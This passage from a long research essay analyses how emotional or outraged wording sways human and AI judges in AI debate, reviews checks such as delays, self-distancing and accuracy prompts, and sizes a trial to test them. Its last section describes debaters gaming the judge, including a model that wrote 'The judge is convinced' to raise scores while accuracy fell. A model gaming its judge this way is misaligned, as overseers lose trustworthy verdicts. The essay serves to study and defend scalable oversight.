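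Models seem easiest to sway when the emotion is prominent and no rule settles the question, which may help explain why the three studies' results differ. The war crimes appeal depended on a legal rule, a precedent addressed that rule, and the sympathetic details were a small part of a very long record. Saim and Jiang's models had one or two lines of text and no rule, and their instructions pointed to the emotion. A rating from 1 to 7 also shows shifts too small to change a two-way verdict. Wu's cases fall in between, with disputed evidence and a long speech but a fixed list of charges. In the city debate, the question of who supplied the barrier figures has a definite answer, like the question in the appeal, while whether 2 children should come before 8 adults is much more like the situations from the forum.

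The human results also seem to conflict, since Saim and Jiang's raters showed no consistent shift and the federal judges showed a large one. But there were only four raters. Each saw all three versions of a situation and could tell that only the emotion had changed, whereas each federal judge saw one defendant.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a 2026 article, gives a specific reason for concern about the children in the city's case. It reports that models showed a larger virtuous-victim effect than people did, meaning a stronger tendency to see victims as morally better. The models showed a smaller halo effect, meaning that one good quality had less influence on how they viewed a person's other qualities.

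### Emotion can also count against the speaker

Lukassen and colleagues gave judges pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer clearer than the other. When the researchers rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. Emotional tone affected these models more than any other irrelevant feature in the tests. The language-model judges of 2026 were less biased overall, although both kinds of judge tended to err on the same prompts.

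A judge could reasonably mark down an anguished answer to an arithmetic problem, because anguish is strange there. But if debate judges respond the same way, A's debater would lose votes by sounding outraged. Support for A might fall from 40% after the plain wording to 28% after the outraged wording, an outrage shift of −12 points. Telling the judge to discount strong language could then push the shift to −20, and a debater with good reason to be angry about hidden crash tests would lose even more votes. A tester should therefore measure the shift in a particular model before choosing any check, and should aim for a shift of zero, not the lowest possible shift.

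### More reasoning before the verdict

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in a study of language models, as it should have if it worked like slow, deliberate thinking in people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a stray number or a choice of wording. Seven models gave 12,350 answers, with limits on their reasoning from 0 to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. They scored 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 (the irrelevant feature had no effect) to 1 (the maximum), a difference within chance.

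The amount of reasoning a model does is also harder to control than the length of a delay, and doubling the token limit may not increase it. When Kraishan allowed Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, it used about 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded a limit of 1,024 in 79% of its answers.

Kraishan's six biases did not include emotion. Madur (2026) came closer in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking on and with it off or at a minimum. Thinking changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 9% for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the ethical theory the models named as their basis, in 9% to 19% of scenarios, so longer reasoning may often produce a new justification for the same verdict.

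In a more encouraging result from Madur, three models gave more consistent verdicts with thinking than without it, and none gave less consistent ones. Ten of the scenarios came in three versions that varied a detail such as a person's race or religion. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without thinking and on one with it. Ignoring such details is a lot like ignoring a debater's tone, but an improvement of two scenarios in ten could easily be luck.

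The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines models that sometimes act against their own moral judgment. Asking them to think about what was at stake before they acted reduced this problem more than an unrelated task of the same length did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the problem was about 30% as large as with the unrelated task. For OLMo-3, which usually ran out of room before it finished reasoning, it was about 72% as large. This fits the Düsseldorf result on waits of equal length. But thinking about the stakes reduced the problem by about the same proportion with and without outside pressure, so it may not protect against pressure in particular. Both models are also small, and acting on their own judgment is an improvement only if that judgment is good.

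Kraishan's most useful result for a designer came from a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The instruction reduced the pull of a stray number in all five cases that had one, although five cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057). In a debate, the request to put each side's best argument into plain words could have a similar effect. The worry about rebound doesn't obviously apply to a model, because the provocative line is in its transcript anyway.

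A model's written reasons, like a person's, may leave out what influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that AI judges' verdicts shifted when two competing answers carried irrelevant labels, such as dates of 2025 or 1950, but the judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations. The federal judges in Posner and Saran's study didn't mention sympathy in their explanations either.

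### Judging as "Andrew"

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested distanced self-talk as a prompt while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to yield to the user's view. Each model had to defend an assigned position on each of 100 debate questions while a user disagreed four times without giving a reason. One prompt began by telling the model that it was "an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning." The other told the model that it was Andrew and described Andrew in the same words. The table shows how long models held their position on average, out of a maximum of 5.

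| Model | "You" prompt | "Andrew" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.81 | 4.56 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 3.27 | 4.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.59 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| o3-mini | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The weaker models improved a great deal, and the stronger ones had little room to improve. That would be useful in training, where the judge is usually the weaker model. But the test rewards holding a position whether or not it is right. A judge that leans toward A after the opening statements should switch to B when B's debater quotes the road agency's report, and a prompt that makes the judge less likely to change its answer could prevent this.

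Hong and colleagues' test with false claims is closer to judging, and the Andrew prompt had no consistent effect in it. Users asked questions that contained a false assumption, then kept insisting that the assumption was true. With the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet held out longer (3.43 turns, up from 3.08), but DeepSeek-v3 gave in sooner (2.87, down from 3.28).

Giving a judge a character has its own risks. In Wu's simulations, the match between a juror's politics and the defendant's background predicted a statement's effect more consistently than the statement's emotional force did. When Carro and colleagues described a judge's personality to the debaters, the debaters tended to choose the side that judge would favor, even against their own earlier views. Posner and Saran tried several roles for GPT-4o, and it responded to sympathy only when they asked it to evaluate the ruling as a legal scholar.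 By their account, it then agreed more often with convicting the sympathetic man, which was the opposite of what the human judges had done and hard to predict from the role's wording.

A safer use of the third person is to apply it to the transcript instead of the judge. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models yielded less to a user's mistaken opinion when the prompt attributed it to a third person than when the user stated it as "I". The difference appeared in every model tested and at every level of expertise the prompt claimed for the person. Software could similarly change a debater's "I am appalled" to "Debater A reports being appalled" before the judge reads it. This is easy to do and doesn't require the model to adopt a persona, but it would leave in charged phrases such as "puts a price on children".

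The self-distancing instruction for human judges also asks what the judge feels, and a version for models should probably leave that out. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, with 1,159 people in a game about punishing unfairness. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer could spend some of their own points to wipe out the divider's earnings. Asking observers to report their emotions before they decided increased punishment. The increase was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. People also punished more after reporting an emotion than after solving a mathematics problem (d = 0.19), which is a slight reason not to ask human judges either. All four models are old by now, and participants rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was rather than describing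 it from an outside observer's viewpoint.

### Instructions about accuracy, bias and consequences

*FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt that told eight AI assistants to stick to the facts. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but seven of them failed more often to acknowledge feelings that deserved acknowledgment, and about half of these new failures were severe. A shorter accuracy prompt had the same side effect in three of four assistants, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still had it in two. The experiment tested how assistants reply to users, not how they decide between two sides, but a judge that becomes colder toward justified feelings might also give too little weight to anger about a real fraud.

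Telling a model to be impartial doesn't make it so. Lukassen and colleagues' instructions said to ignore the order of the two answers, yet all eight typed decision models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. The language-model judges of 2026 hardly did, but every judge received the instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped them. Carro and colleagues told their judge to remain objective, and it still favored whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. (The second speaker also has an extra chance to reply, which may deserve some credit.)

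An instruction about feelings can also weaken a model's response to the law. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it still ignored the defendant's character, but the precedent no longer made a detectable difference to its rulings. "Disregard emotional appeals" is the opposite instruction, but a designer should check it for the same kind of side effect. Neither Saim and Jiang nor Wu tested any instruction meant to reduce the influence they measured.

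None of the studies here gave a model judge a form for listing costs and benefits. The punishment game gives an indirect reason to try one, because the price of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's. The two reasoning models were more sensitive to the price than the other two, but reported emotion was still the strongest predictor of what they did.

A's wording could still influence the weight that the judge gives a child, but with a model, a designer can test for this using a comparison that no single person can provide. The designer can get the weight from one copy of the model given no transcript, a second given the plain wording and a third given the outraged wording. If the second and third copies give different weights over many runs, the wording has changed the weight. If both differ from the first by the same amount, the arguments themselves probably changed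 it.

### Check by check

Choosing a more capable judge has better support than any of the four checks, since the strongest models' judgments shifted least in Saim and Jiang's tests. But debate is supposed to work when the judge is weaker than the debaters, so designers can't rely on having one. None of the results in the table comes from a debate in which one side tried to provoke outrage.

| Check | Counterpart for a model | Result so far |
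|---|---|---|
| Forced delay | An idle wait | Untested, but it changes nothing the model works from. |
| Forced delay | A longer limit on reasoning | Tested and unhelpful against six other biases. |
| Forced delay | Reasoning about what is at stake | Tested and helpful in two small models, though not for judging debates. |
| Self-distancing | Answering as "Andrew" | Tested and helpful for holding a position, mainly in weaker models. No consistent benefit against false claims. |
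| Accuracy prompt | The same instruction | Tested and helpful against sycophancy, at some cost to justified feelings. Untested on debate verdicts. |
| Cost-benefit prompt | The same form | Untested. |

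## Putting the checks into a judging procedure and testing it

Recent debate experiments offer a procedure to build on. In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 human judges on scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the 3D printing of human organs. In the basic version, each judge chose between two opposing statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn. After a simple attention check, they chose and rated again. The instructions told them to read the debate carefully and not to look anything up. Carro and colleagues mention no time limit on reading, but dropped people who finished suspiciously fast.

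Among the 92 judges in the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who started with a mistaken belief about the general topic gained the most, from 20% to 44%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy stayed at about 50%, although the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked more of their judges. They recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views of the pandemic to judge claims about COVID-19. Each judge gave a first verdict with a confidence rating, wrote at least 50 characters of feedback in each of three rounds, then gave a second verdict with another rating and written reasons. A debate took about 11 minutes, and judges completed 8.8 debates on average.

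Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage a little, because Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already worked with the single adviser, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

Liu and colleagues controlled their judges' time most closely. Judges could not open the next turn until a countdown ended. The countdowns were based on a reading speed of 600 words per minute, so they totaled only 61 to 83 seconds per debate. That is enough to stop people from skipping the text, but not to make them reflect. Judges also did a practice debate with feedback and earned an extra $0.50 for a correct verdict.

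No published debate experiment seems to have tested any of the four checks. Liu and colleagues came closest, because they reworded one side's case while leaving the evidence almost unchanged. They suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before voting, but they did not test this. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This gives some reason to expect an accuracy prompt to help, although careful readers may have been more likely to notice the physical evidence in the first place.

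The gains in accuracy also come from fairly calm debates. Carro's and Rahman's teams both told their debaters to use persuasive rhetoric, and Rahman's team told theirs that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty." Even so, Rahman's debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or appealed to empathy, according to two AI models' ratings of the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Those debaters had not been trained against the judges, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain if debaters had learned that outrage wins.

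The procedure needs to be tested separately on AI judges, because one that helps people could easily do nothing for a model or make its judgments worse. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

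### One judge or several

Carro and colleagues also grouped human judges who had read the same debate into threes and combined their answers. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

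In one experiment, discussion did not make judges more accurate. They talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion also polarized mock jurors, so there is little reason to include it in the procedure.

Voting has a less obvious drawback when outrage is the problem. It improves accuracy because different judges make different mistakes, but outrage pushes many judges in the same direction. If each of three judges independently chooses A with probability *p*, the majority chooses A with probability

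3*p*² − 2*p*³.

In the city debate, 40% of judges choose A after the plain wording and 58% after the outraged wording. When panels of three decide by majority vote, A wins 35% and 62% of the time, so the shift caused by outraged wording grows from 18 points to 27. A designer who adopted voting for its accuracy would therefore have given A's debater more to gain from outrage.

A more varied panel would shift less. If one of the three judges is unaffected by the wording and chooses A 40% of the time either way, the panel chooses A 53% of the time after the outraged wording, and the shift is back to 18 points. But such a judge is hard to find, particularly among AI models. *Judge hacking*, by Voudouris and colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could make judges harder to exploit, and warns that a jury with a shared bias would not. *SLMJury* (2026), which had small language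 models mark answers as right or wrong, illustrates the difficulty. The best of ten three-model panels scored 89.61% and the best single model scored 89.55%, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found more benefit from variety when AI judges discussed a debate. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed several models and personas, but fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, in panels of seven copies of one model. They can't say whether the models or the personas made the difference.

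For important verdicts, three separate votes with no discussion seem worth the extra effort. Counting the votes equally would be safer at first, since an angry judge may also be a confident one. A designer can weight them by confidence once a trial shows that outraged wording doesn't make judges surer of themselves.

### The procedure in order

The table assembles the checks into one procedure for a human judge. The times are rough estimates for a debate of about 600 words.

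| Step | Choice | Alternative | Minutes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Before the debate, say that strong language is not evidence either way, and announce a review of how the judge decides. | Say this after the debate. | 0.5 | Weak |
| First opinion | Ask for a side and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. | Ask for nothing until the end. | 0.5 | Good for measuring change, untested as a check |
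| Debate | Let the judge read at their own pace. | Put a countdown on each turn. | 3 | Moderate that debate helps people and that hurry doesn't |
| Wait with the form | Lock the verdict for two minutes while the judge fills in the cost-benefit form. | Use the form without the lock. | 2 | Weak for the form, weaker for the lock |
| Accuracy question | Ask which factual claim matters most, how likely it is to be true and which passage supports that. | Remind the judge that accuracy matters. | 1 | Moderate for sharing news, weak for verdicts |
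| Verdict | Ask for the best objection to the judge's choice, then the vote, a confidence rating and reasons. | Ask for the vote alone. | 1 | Indirect |

The whole procedure takes about 8 minutes. A plain version with only a first opinion, the debate and a vote would take about 4. Over 200 verdicts, the checks would add about 13 hours and 20 minutes to a judge's work.

Asking for a first opinion is the most debatable choice, because people who have committed to a position tend to defend it. The debate experiments suggest that the commitment is not very strong. A quarter of the judges in Carro and colleagues' basic version changed their answer after the debate, as did 24% to 28% of Rahman and colleagues' judges. Neither team had a comparison group that gave no first opinion, so more judges might have changed their minds if they had not stated an opinion first. The first opinion is still worth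 collecting, because it shows whether the debate changed each judge's view and in which direction.

In the city debate, the judge can also say in the first opinion how many adults would have to be saved to matter as much as one child saved. The judge answers again on the form after reading both sides. Comparing judges who read the plain version with judges who read the outraged version can show whether an argument or its wording changed their minds, which can't be determined from one judge's change of mind. The same comparison works with copies of a model.

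The form comes before the accuracy question because filling it in helps the judge see which facts matter. Someone who has just written "8 adults, if the barrier figures are right" has a reason to check who supplied the figures. This order also puts the accuracy question close to the vote, which makes sense because the effect of such prompts may wear off quickly. The judge should be able to correct the form after answering the accuracy question.

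Self-distancing is not in the table because its effect on debate verdicts is unknown and it may weaken moral concerns that should count. A judge who arrives angry about something else could still spend a minute self-distancing before opening the transcript. A designer who wants to use it for anger at a debater should test it separately.

Judges give written reasons so that a reviewer can check whether they misread a passage or ignored the road agency's report.

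### A trial large enough to answer the question

The central comparison needs four groups of judges. Half the judges read A's case in plain words and half in outraged words, and a random half of each use the checks. Two more groups test whether the checks weaken judges' response to facts. In these groups, A's debater proves in plain words that the manufacturer supplied the figures and hid crash tests in which the barriers failed.

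| Share choosing A | Plain wording | Outraged wording | Plain wording, proven fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 40% | 58% | 70% |
| With checks | 40% | 50% | 70%, if the checks do no harm |

In this example, the checks reduce the outrage shift from 18 points to 10, and the trial has to detect that 8-point reduction. The estimate of the reduction combines four separate shares, and each adds its own random error. With *n* judges in a cell, the variance of a share *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the 5% significance level, the reduction must be 1.96 + 0.842 times its standard error, and the square of that sum is about 7.85. The number of judges per cell is therefore

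*n* = 7.85 × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells] / 0.08².

The four terms are 0.24, 0.2436, 0.24 and 0.25, which add up to 0.9736. This gives *n* = 7.85 × 0.9736 / 0.0064 ≈ 1,194, or about 1,200 judges per cell and 4,800 in all.

Comparing only the two outraged cells, 58% against 50%, would take about 1,200 judges (600 per cell), a quarter of the full trial's total, but it couldn't distinguish checks that weaken outrage from checks that lower support for A under any wording. A trial the size of the existing debate experiments would be too small. With 369 judges split over four cells, as many as Liu and colleagues had, a tester could reliably detect only a reduction of about 29 points in the shift, which is larger than the shift itself.

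The real effects may be smaller than those in the example. Liu and colleagues' tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 points. If outrage did the same and the checks halved the effect, the trial would need more than 4,000 judges per cell. A pilot without any checks is therefore worth running first. About 240 judges, half for each wording, are enough to detect an 18-point shift. If the pilot finds no shift, the checks have nothing to reduce, and the tester needs more provocative debates or a different problem to study.

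Adjusting for judges' first answers can reduce the number of judges the trial needs. If three-quarters of judges keep their first answer and the two sides start out about equally popular, first and final answers have a correlation of about 0.5. The adjustment then removes about a quarter of the random variation (0.5² = 0.25), so 900 judges per cell would give the same precision as 1,200 without it. Since the correlation in a new set of debates is hard to predict, it makes sense to recruit all 1,200 and treat any gain in precision as a margin of safety.

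The two fraud cells bring the total to 7,200 judges. With 1,200 judges in each cell, the trial can estimate to within about 5 points how much the checks weaken the response to the fraud. A true charge made in angry words is a harder test, because the instruction about strong language might lead judges to discount the charge. Adding two cells that present the fraud in angry words would raise the total to 9,600.

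Liu and colleagues paid $18 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, with 4 extra minutes for each judge who uses the checks, 7,200 judges would cost about $37,000 before bonuses and recruitment fees. That is expensive for a psychology experiment but not for a laboratory that plans to train models on the verdicts.

The trial should use many debates, because a result from the city's case alone might depend on something peculiar to children and road barriers. With 40 debates, each version would have 30 judges in each cell. The outraged wording should go to each side equally often, and to the correct side as often as the incorrect one where a correct answer exists. Speaking order should be balanced too, because judges in Liu and colleagues' study were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference large enough to hide the effect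 of a check. Independent readers should confirm that the plain and outraged versions make the same factual claims.

Some choices in the design and analysis matter as much as the number of judges. The tester should count every judge who votes, including those who filled in the form badly, because a real procedure will have such judges too. Questions about how angry the judge felt should come after the verdict, so that they don't influence it. Judges working without the checks should not see the question about how many adults equal one child, because it is part of the form.

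A successful trial would show only that the whole set of checks works. To learn which steps to drop, a designer would need a much larger trial. The two-minute lock is the obvious candidate. If removing it changed the outrage shift by 4 points instead of 8, detecting the difference would take four times as many judges, nearly 4,800 per cell. When a step takes only a minute or two, keeping it may be easier than finding out whether it helps.

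### How the procedure could fail

Some failures would be visible in an ordinary trial if the tester knew where to look.

- Judges may click through the steps. They would submit the form as soon as the lock ends, repeat the same sentence in every debate or paste in text from the transcript. A simple comprehension question catches few of them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 2 of 400 people failed the question about the story, but 29 read faster than 400 words per minute.
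- Prompts may lose their force with repetition. The checks would reduce the outrage shift in a judge's first debates but not in later ones, and answers on the form would get shorter. A trial with one debate per judge can't detect this. If 1,200 of the judges went on to seven more debates, their last four would supply as many verdicts per cell as the main trial, though verdicts from the same judge are not fully independent.
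- All verdicts may shift equally. Support for A would fall by about as much after the plain wording as after the outraged wording, leaving the outrage shift at 18 points.
- The checks may suppress warranted outrage. Proof of the fraud would raise support for A much less with the checks than without them, and judges' reasons might mention the hidden crash tests but dismiss them as rhetoric.

If judges click through the form without thinking, random review and fewer debates per session would probably help more than a longer lock, which gives bored judges more time to do something else. Varying the wording of the questions may keep them effective for longer. If the form shifts all verdicts equally, it needs new questions, and the most likely cause is a line that asks for numbers without leaving room for duties or promises. If judges respond less strongly to fraud, the designer should first remove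 the instruction about strong language and test again, because that instruction is the most likely to make judges discount a true accusation.

### When debaters learn the form

A trial uses finished transcripts, but training changes the debaters in response to the judge. Once the procedure determines who wins, training will favor whatever arguments do well under it. Suppose A's debater starts to write, "The cost of Option B is two small coffins." The sentence fits the form's line for consequences, and a hurried judge may copy it there. The form would then repeat A's language, which it was supposed to replace with a plain comparison. The debater can exploit the line about duties in the same way, by writing "Option B abandons two children whom the city could have saved" and leaving out the 8 adults whom Option A abandons.

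Keeping the questions secret would offer little protection over a long training run. The debater can learn to phrase its case this way without seeing the form, as long as doing so wins more often.

Kenton and colleagues saw a crude version of this when they trained a model to solve mathematics problems for an AI judge, with no opponent. The model began to add comments such as "The judge is convinced" to its answers. According to the Google DeepMind team's summary, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose only briefly and then fell. Training with an opponent reduced the problem.

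The same gap between winning and being right would be a warning sign in debate. A designer can mix in debates with known answers and check whether the debaters become more persuasive to judges without the verdicts becoming more accurate. The city's case has no known answer, so the designer has to monitor the judges' forms instead. If phrases from the transcript appear more often in the judges' answers, or the average weight they give to a child rises after each round of training, the debaters may have learned to tailor their arguments to the form.

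The clearest test is to measure the outrage shift again with new transcripts. After each round of training, a writer or a separate model produces a plain version of the debaters' latest arguments with the same factual claims, and new judges read either the debaters' version or the plain one. The shift might still be 10 points with the transcripts from the original trial but 16 with the new ones, a change that a designer would miss by using only the old transcripts.

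An extra chance to reply may help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge, adding a rebuttal after the critic's turn brought accuracy nearly up to the level of the stronger judge without the rebuttal. In the city debate, another turn for each side would let B's debater point out that eight people would die under Option A. But Kenton and colleagues' result came from mathematics, which is very different from a choice between lives, and a reply that also provokes outrage might only leave the judge angry at both sides.

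Designers could also write several versions of the form, with the same content in different words, and assign them at random so that no single phrase fits them all. A diverse jury works on the same principle, since a line that provokes one judge may not provoke another. But Carro and colleagues' debaters argued fixed positions and did not train against the panels, so their results don't show whether a jury would withstand debaters that had trained against it. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial for a jury to hold up against the worst arguments a debater could find, and an average over ordinary debates can't establish that.

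The designer can repeat the measurement with only about 385 judges for each wording, all using the checks, and estimate the current shift to within 7 points. If the shift has climbed back toward 18 points, the designer should stop training on the verdicts until new questions have brought it down.
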